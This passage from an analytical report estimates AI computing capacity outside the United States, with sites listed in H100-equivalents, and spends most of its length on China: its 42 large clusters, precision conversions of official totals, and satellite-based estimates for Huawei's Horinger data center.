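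The other systems in the table are much smaller. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists the Abu Dhabi system as operational. The German, French, Japanese, South Korean and Indian entries come from Air Street Press's Compute Index.

| Country | Site or system | Approximate H100e | Highest threshold met |
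|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | DayOne, Nusajaya | 160,000 or more | Major site |
| France | Mistral | 35,000 | Service, if all at one running site |
| Germany | Deutsche Telekom, Munich | 25,000 | Service |
| Germany | JUPITER | 24,000 | Service |
| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | 10,000 | Service, barely |
| Japan | SoftBank | 10,000 | Service, barely, if all at one site |
| South Korea | Naver Cloud | 10,000 | Service, barely, if all at one site |
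| India | E2E Networks | 2,600 | Single copy |

This list is almost certainly incomplete. The earlier estimates of tracked and untracked capacity imply that the world had about 35 million H100e in late November 2026. If 18 percent of that capacity was outside the United States and China, other countries had about 6.3 million H100e. Even with a generous estimate for Nusajaya, the systems in the table together have less than a tenth of that. American cloud companies probably own much of the rest, and they rarely disclose how many accelerators they have in each country.

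The evidence for Britain is mainly plans. Xie and colleagues expect Britain to have 1.4 GW of AI-oriented capacity in 2030, which would rank it third in the world after the United States and China. But they expect these facilities' electricity use to grow 28-fold from 2024, to 8.1 terawatt-hours a year. This implies that the whole country's facilities used an average of only about 33 MW in 2024, which is too little for one major site built with the chips of the time.

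Norway is harder to judge. It appears among the countries with both American and Chinese operators, but most projects in that dataset have no public chip count, which makes it hard to identify sites above a threshold. The Humain project in Saudi Arabia and South Korea's national program were still announcements in July 2026.

If companies carried out all their plans, the national shares would change a great deal. In the Federal Reserve data, countries outside the United States, the European Union and China would have listed clusters equivalent to about 33 million H100s by 2030. That is more than all the AI computing power chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The American total would be about 41 million, or only 54 percent of listed capacity outside China. Xie and colleagues give the United States a much higher share in 2030, partly because they discount early-stage projects.

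Malaysia shows why such discounts make sense. Xie and colleagues expect its AI data centers to use eight times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. But on November 13, 2026, with new American chip controls expected soon, banking executives said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centers there had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

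### Government-backed projects

Many governments want AI capacity at home so they don't have to depend on American or Chinese companies. CNAS counted 185 "sovereign AI" projects as of June 2026. To qualify, a project needs government backing, substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data, and an explicit link to national strategic interests. About 59 percent of them, roughly 109, involve infrastructure such as data centers and supercomputers. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

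The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent. CNAS cautions that these totals combine early plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are a poor measure of working capacity.

Even for a working system, the budget can be a misleading measure of capacity. The Abu Dhabi cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, or as much as $885,000 per GPU. Anthropic's TPU deal costs roughly $58,000 per chip, so the Abu Dhabi budget must cover much more than accelerators. Capacity estimates based on investment, like those of Richardson and colleagues, may be misleading for the same reason.

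The infrastructure projects in the index range from national clouds to small university systems. France's Adastra2 is a working public supercomputer with 112 AMD accelerators, roughly a hundredth of what the service threshold requires. A planned Spanish project for health research has a budget of $97 million, but its sponsors haven't specified any accelerators. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for a system that it expects about 100 people to use in the first year. The index puts all three in the same category as the cloud in Abu Dhabi.

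Government backing seldom removes the dependence on American companies. More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner. Four fifths of those, or about half of all infrastructure and model projects, have at least one American partner. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent since April 2026, but CNAS still finds it hard to imagine a government project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

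Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement sponsors and owns the Abu Dhabi cloud but does not operate it. One aim of the project is to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate. Oracle operates the cloud with Nvidia's chips, on infrastructure from the Emirati company G42. The government has territorial authority over the site, but the United States has authority over Oracle and can restrict the supply of replacement chips.

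## China's clusters and why the estimates differ

China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration, which is in charge of national data policy. The agency published the count on June 8, 2026, in its annual report on digital development. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) reports that the agency also put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations per second), the second-largest total in the world. *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群* (Wang, 2026) describes a National Energy Administration report that also gives 42 clusters. Neither article names the clusters, their owners or their chips.

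Two official figures for China's computing capacity at the end of June 2026 differ by about 10 percent. CCTV News' *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (2026) gives 2,185 exaflops, up 177 percent in a year. That growth fits the 788 exaflops that a vice minister of industry announced for June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 exaflops, up 50.9 percent since December, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That growth fits the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 exaflops for December 2025. The industry ministry and the National Data Administration presumably keep separate series, so a growth rate that mixes them will be wrong.

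Neither figure came with a new count of clusters, but at least three more began operating in 2026, in Shenzhen, in Zhengzhou and at a China Telecom site in the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. The industry ministry's plan for 2030 calls for more clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 accelerators and a national total of 9,800 exaflops, according to CCTV News' *十万卡集群将越来越多，事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026).

### Which precision the total uses

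Chips calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a total in petaflops is ambiguous unless it comes with a precision. The National Data Administration labels its 1.59 million petaflops as 16-bit. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops at that precision, half its 8-bit speed:

1.59 million petaflops ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The conversion works for chips that double their speed at 8 bits, as most recent accelerators do. If the figure had been 8-bit, it would have equaled only 0.8 million H100e.

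Other official totals use different precisions. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告* (2025) put the country's computing power at 280 exaflops at the end of 2024. That figure is at 32-bit precision and covers all computing, not just AI, so comparing it with the later 1,590 exaflops would wrongly suggest that China's AI capacity had grown more than fivefold in a year. The two figures for June 2026 are probably 16-bit, because they continue the recent series. If so, they equal 2.2 and 2.4 million H100e, and the 2030 target equals 9.9 million, about half of what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

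### Who owns the clusters

The main owners of China's clusters are cloud and internet companies, state telecom companies and local governments, but there is little evidence of how many accelerators each one has. *云计算产业发展研究报告* (2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, lists Alibaba, China Telecom, China Mobile, Huawei and Tencent as the leaders in renting out basic cloud infrastructure. The list covers the whole cloud market, including ordinary servers and storage, so it is only a rough guide to who owns AI chips.

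Huawei owns the chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Alibaba has its site at Zhangbei. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, may own and use the chips at a larger site in Inner Mongolia run by the data center company VNET, though Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* page marks this as speculative. The page estimates the site's capacity at 123,000 H100e, which would make it a major site. If all its chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C, as Epoch believes, the site has about 162,000 of them.

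China Telecom also runs a platform that connects more than 77 exaflops of computing power. CAICT describes this capacity as connected to the platform, so some of it may belong to other companies.

Local governments have paid for many AI computing centers, either directly or through state-owned companies. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) found that use varied widely between centers and that those led by local governments in particular had yet to deliver their full value. A center can therefore have enough hardware to serve a model and still have few customers.

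### What 10,000 cards amount to

Chinese sources usually count accelerators as "cards", whatever their speed. The table shows how much computing power 10,000 cards could provide.

| Accelerator | H100e per card | H100e in 10,000 cards | Cards for 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1,500 | about 67,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 3,200 | about 32,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 5,000 | about 20,000 |
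| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 7,600 | about 13,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 25,000 | about 4,000 |

The 950DT is newer than the 910C but slower by this measure. Huawei gave it smaller processor dies, probably to get more working chips from each wafer, according to Epoch AI (2026). A cluster's card count can therefore rise while its computing power falls.

H100e somewhat understates how useful Huawei's chips are for inference. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and nearly the same memory bandwidth. Ten thousand 910Cs fall short of the service threshold, but they could hold more users' conversations in memory than 10,000 H100s. However, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to reach a smaller share of their peak speed than Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is less mature.

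The Shenzhen cluster opened on March 26, 2026, with about 14,000 Ascend 910Cs and an advertised 14,000 petaflops, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* (2026). The two numbers give different results:

14,000 petaflops ÷ 0.99 ≈ 14,100 H100e

14,000 cards × 0.76 ≈ 10,600 H100e

The advertised total implies one petaflop per card, about a third more than Epoch's ratio gives at 16 bits. The project may have rounded up, or it may have more cards than reported. The cluster meets the service threshold on both calculations, though only narrowly on the second. If the 14,000 petaflops were measured at 8 bits, the cluster would have about 7,100 H100e and fall below the threshold.

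In July 2026 the server maker Sugon showed a 100,000-card system, the Dawning 8000, at a conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) called it the first such system made in China. In August CCTV News reported that the first all-domestic 100,000-card system had started running in Zhengzhou, which is presumably the same machine. Neither gave its speed in petaflops, but an engineer told CCTV that the system does as much in one second as all of humanity could calculate in 200 years. If each person does one calculation per second:

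8 billion people × 200 years × 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or 50,000 petaflops

That is about 50,000 H100e at 16 bits, or 25,000 at 8 bits. A publicity line is a weak basis for an estimate, but half a petaflop per card is a believable speed for a Chinese chip. The system would easily meet the service threshold but fall well short of 100,000 H100e. It also splits its time between AI and scientific computing, running more than 300 kinds of task in 26 fields.

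DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference, according to TechNode (2026), which cites Bloomberg. After the same correction, the chips would equal about 81,000 H100e. The site is designed for roughly a gigawatt and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

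### How many of the 42 meet the service threshold

For many clusters, whether they qualify depends on chips that nobody has identified. China Mobile's cluster in Hohhot has about 20,000 cards from several manufacturers, according to Economic Information Daily's *六张网里的“硬科技”丨一个万卡智算集群构建“超级大脑* (2026). The cluster would have 15,000 H100e and qualify if all the cards matched the 910C, but it would have 6,400 and fall short if they were closer to an A100.

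The official total allows a rough calculation. Suppose the 42 clusters contain a third of China's 1.6 million H100e, and VNET's site is one of them:

(533,000 − 123,000) ÷ 41 ≈ 10,000 H100e per remaining cluster

If the 42 clusters contain one third of the national total, the average remaining cluster is right at the service threshold. If they contain half, the average rises to about 17,000 and most of them probably pass. If they contain a quarter, it falls below 7,000 and most probably fail. Nobody has published the actual share. Plausibly, 10 to 30 of the 42 pass, but this is a judgment, and a few very large clusters could raise the average while most of the others stayed below the threshold.

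The official count also misses some sites that would qualify. A cluster of 4,000 B200s provides 10,000 H100e but has far fewer than 10,000 cards. Several smaller clusters on one campus could together qualify as a site, although none would be among the 42.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Estimating a Chinese campus's capacity in H100e takes a lot of work, as the Horinger data center shows. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, started with satellite images of three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, so its buildings are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Epoch's cooling model gave a combined IT power of 286 MW for the four finished buildings that remained.

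Next the researchers looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, colored ghost images around the fans indicate that the blades were moving. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. A local government notice implied that the fourth was complete in September but not yet in use.

To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs them about four months after they are sold and checked what it was selling at the right time for each building. With 76 percent of the racks occupied, the three working buildings would hold 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs:

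105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e, plus a little more for the 910Bs

The published estimate for Horinger is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000, so it almost certainly meets the service threshold and could be a major site. It could serve about 93 million chat users at OpenAI's ratio of users to hardware, though Huawei probably rents the chips to customers who use them for many other purposes.

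Epoch AI's 170 MW figure for the site already allows for the empty racks. Seventy-six percent of 286 MW is 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch expects once the fourth building opens. Filling the racks would therefore raise power and computing together, and the site would still have only about 480 H100e per megawatt because of Huawei's chips.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Epoch's later estimate for Colossus 2 lowers the share to 5.5 percent. Even the upper end of the interval for Horinger's computing power is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's.

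Horinger has grown quickly, which matters for comparing it with older figures.

| Date | Working AI buildings | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| Late December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

The site had less than a quarter of its present capacity when officials counted the 42 clusters. The fifth building can reportedly hold 100,000 cards, but Epoch expects the building to add only 37,000 H100e because Epoch assumes slower Ascend 950DTs and the same share of empty racks.

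### Reconciling the national totals

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 to 10 percent. Much of the difference depends on whether the estimates include chips that entered the country outside official trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the source of the median of 660,000 H100e mentioned earlier for these chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk gave a lower estimate of 452,000, but its interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million largely overlaps Epoch's.

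The same Epoch report implies that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and its own production. The table lists these figures with the others, along with their shares of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

| Measure | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by Chinese companies, in Epoch's ownership data | about 1.05 million | just over 5% |
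| Legal imports and domestic production | about 1.2 million | 6% |
| The same plus the median for unrecorded imports | about 1.9 million | 9% |
| Chips in China, in Epoch's import data | about 2 million | about 10% |
| Official Chinese total, converted from 16-bit speed | 1.6 million | 8% |

Unrecorded imports are enough to explain most of the gap between 5 and 10 percent. A chip that reached China by an unrecorded route would probably appear in the ownership data under another buyer, or among the owners Epoch AI can't name. The import data are meant to show where chips ended up. The periods also differ a little, because Epoch calculates the 10 percent from all capacity added since 2022.

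The official total lies between the two, perhaps partly because it covers only working equipment. About 80 percent of the chips sold worldwide were running at the end of 2025. If the same was true in China, 1.9 million H100e of chips would mean 1.5 million in operation, close to the official 1.6 million.

But the match could be a coincidence. If the whole country's petaflops were inflated as much as the Shenzhen cluster's appear to be, correcting for this would lower the official total to 1.2 million H100e, which equals legal imports and domestic production alone. The official figure therefore doesn't show whether Chinese statisticians count unrecorded chips, or how many of those chips exist.

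The ministry's total rose by about 1,400 exaflops from June 2025 to June 2026, or 1.4 million H100e at 16 bits. Huawei, the largest Chinese chipmaker, is on course to produce 880,000 H100e in all of 2026, and it made little more than half as many chips in 2025. Other Chinese manufacturers and foreign chips must have supplied much of the increase, unless the ministry began counting sites it had previously missed.

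### Many smaller sites, or larger ones out of view

Outsiders have found few very large AI sites in China. Its capacity may be spread over many small and medium-sized sites, or outsiders may be unable to see some of the largest.

Epoch's search supports the first explanation. Cottier and Bye looked for AI data centers across China's major hubs, studied the leading candidates in depth, and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's site and Huawei's site at Wuhu. Epoch's revised figure for Wuhu, 53,000 H100e, is well below Horinger's. The search was in the right places, since the eight national computing hubs had 80 percent of China's AI computing power in 2025, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). By mid-2026 they had nearly 90 percent. But each hub is a region with many sites, so these percentages don't mean that the individual sites are large.

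Provincial figures are consistent with this. Jiangsu had 65.5 exaflops of AI computing power and 284 data centers at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). At 16-bit precision, the whole province had about 66,000 H100e, less than Horinger alone has now. CAICT considers centers of around 100 petaflops, or roughly 100 H100e, sufficient for inference. Such a center could hold a copy of many large open models but has only a hundredth of the capacity the service threshold requires.

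The first argument for hidden sites is that only a small share of China's total computing capacity can be located. VNET's site, Horinger, Wuhu and Zhangbei together have about 290,000 H100e, or 12 to 13 percent of the official national totals for June 2026. The government's own monitoring is also incomplete. Its platform covered 857,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, a little over half of the official total, and just over 60 percent by August 2026.

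Some large clusters are known only from their owners' statements. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If all 50,000 were 910Cs, the cluster would have 38,000 H100e, more than most of the 42 can have.

Electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal unknown AI sites. Chinese data centers of all kinds used 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Wang, an average of 19 GW. Even at Horinger's low efficiency, 1.6 million H100e need only about 3.3 GW of IT power. Several 200 MW sites would barely change the national total.

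The limited supply of chips makes the first explanation stronger for the largest sites. A hidden site the size of Colossus 2 would need 1.5 million H100e, at least 60 percent of the capacity China reported in June 2026, and the rest would probably not be enough to fill the known clusters. The explanation is weaker for sites the size of Horinger. Five more of them would need about 400,000 H100e, less than a fifth of the official total, and outsiders could easily have missed some of them.
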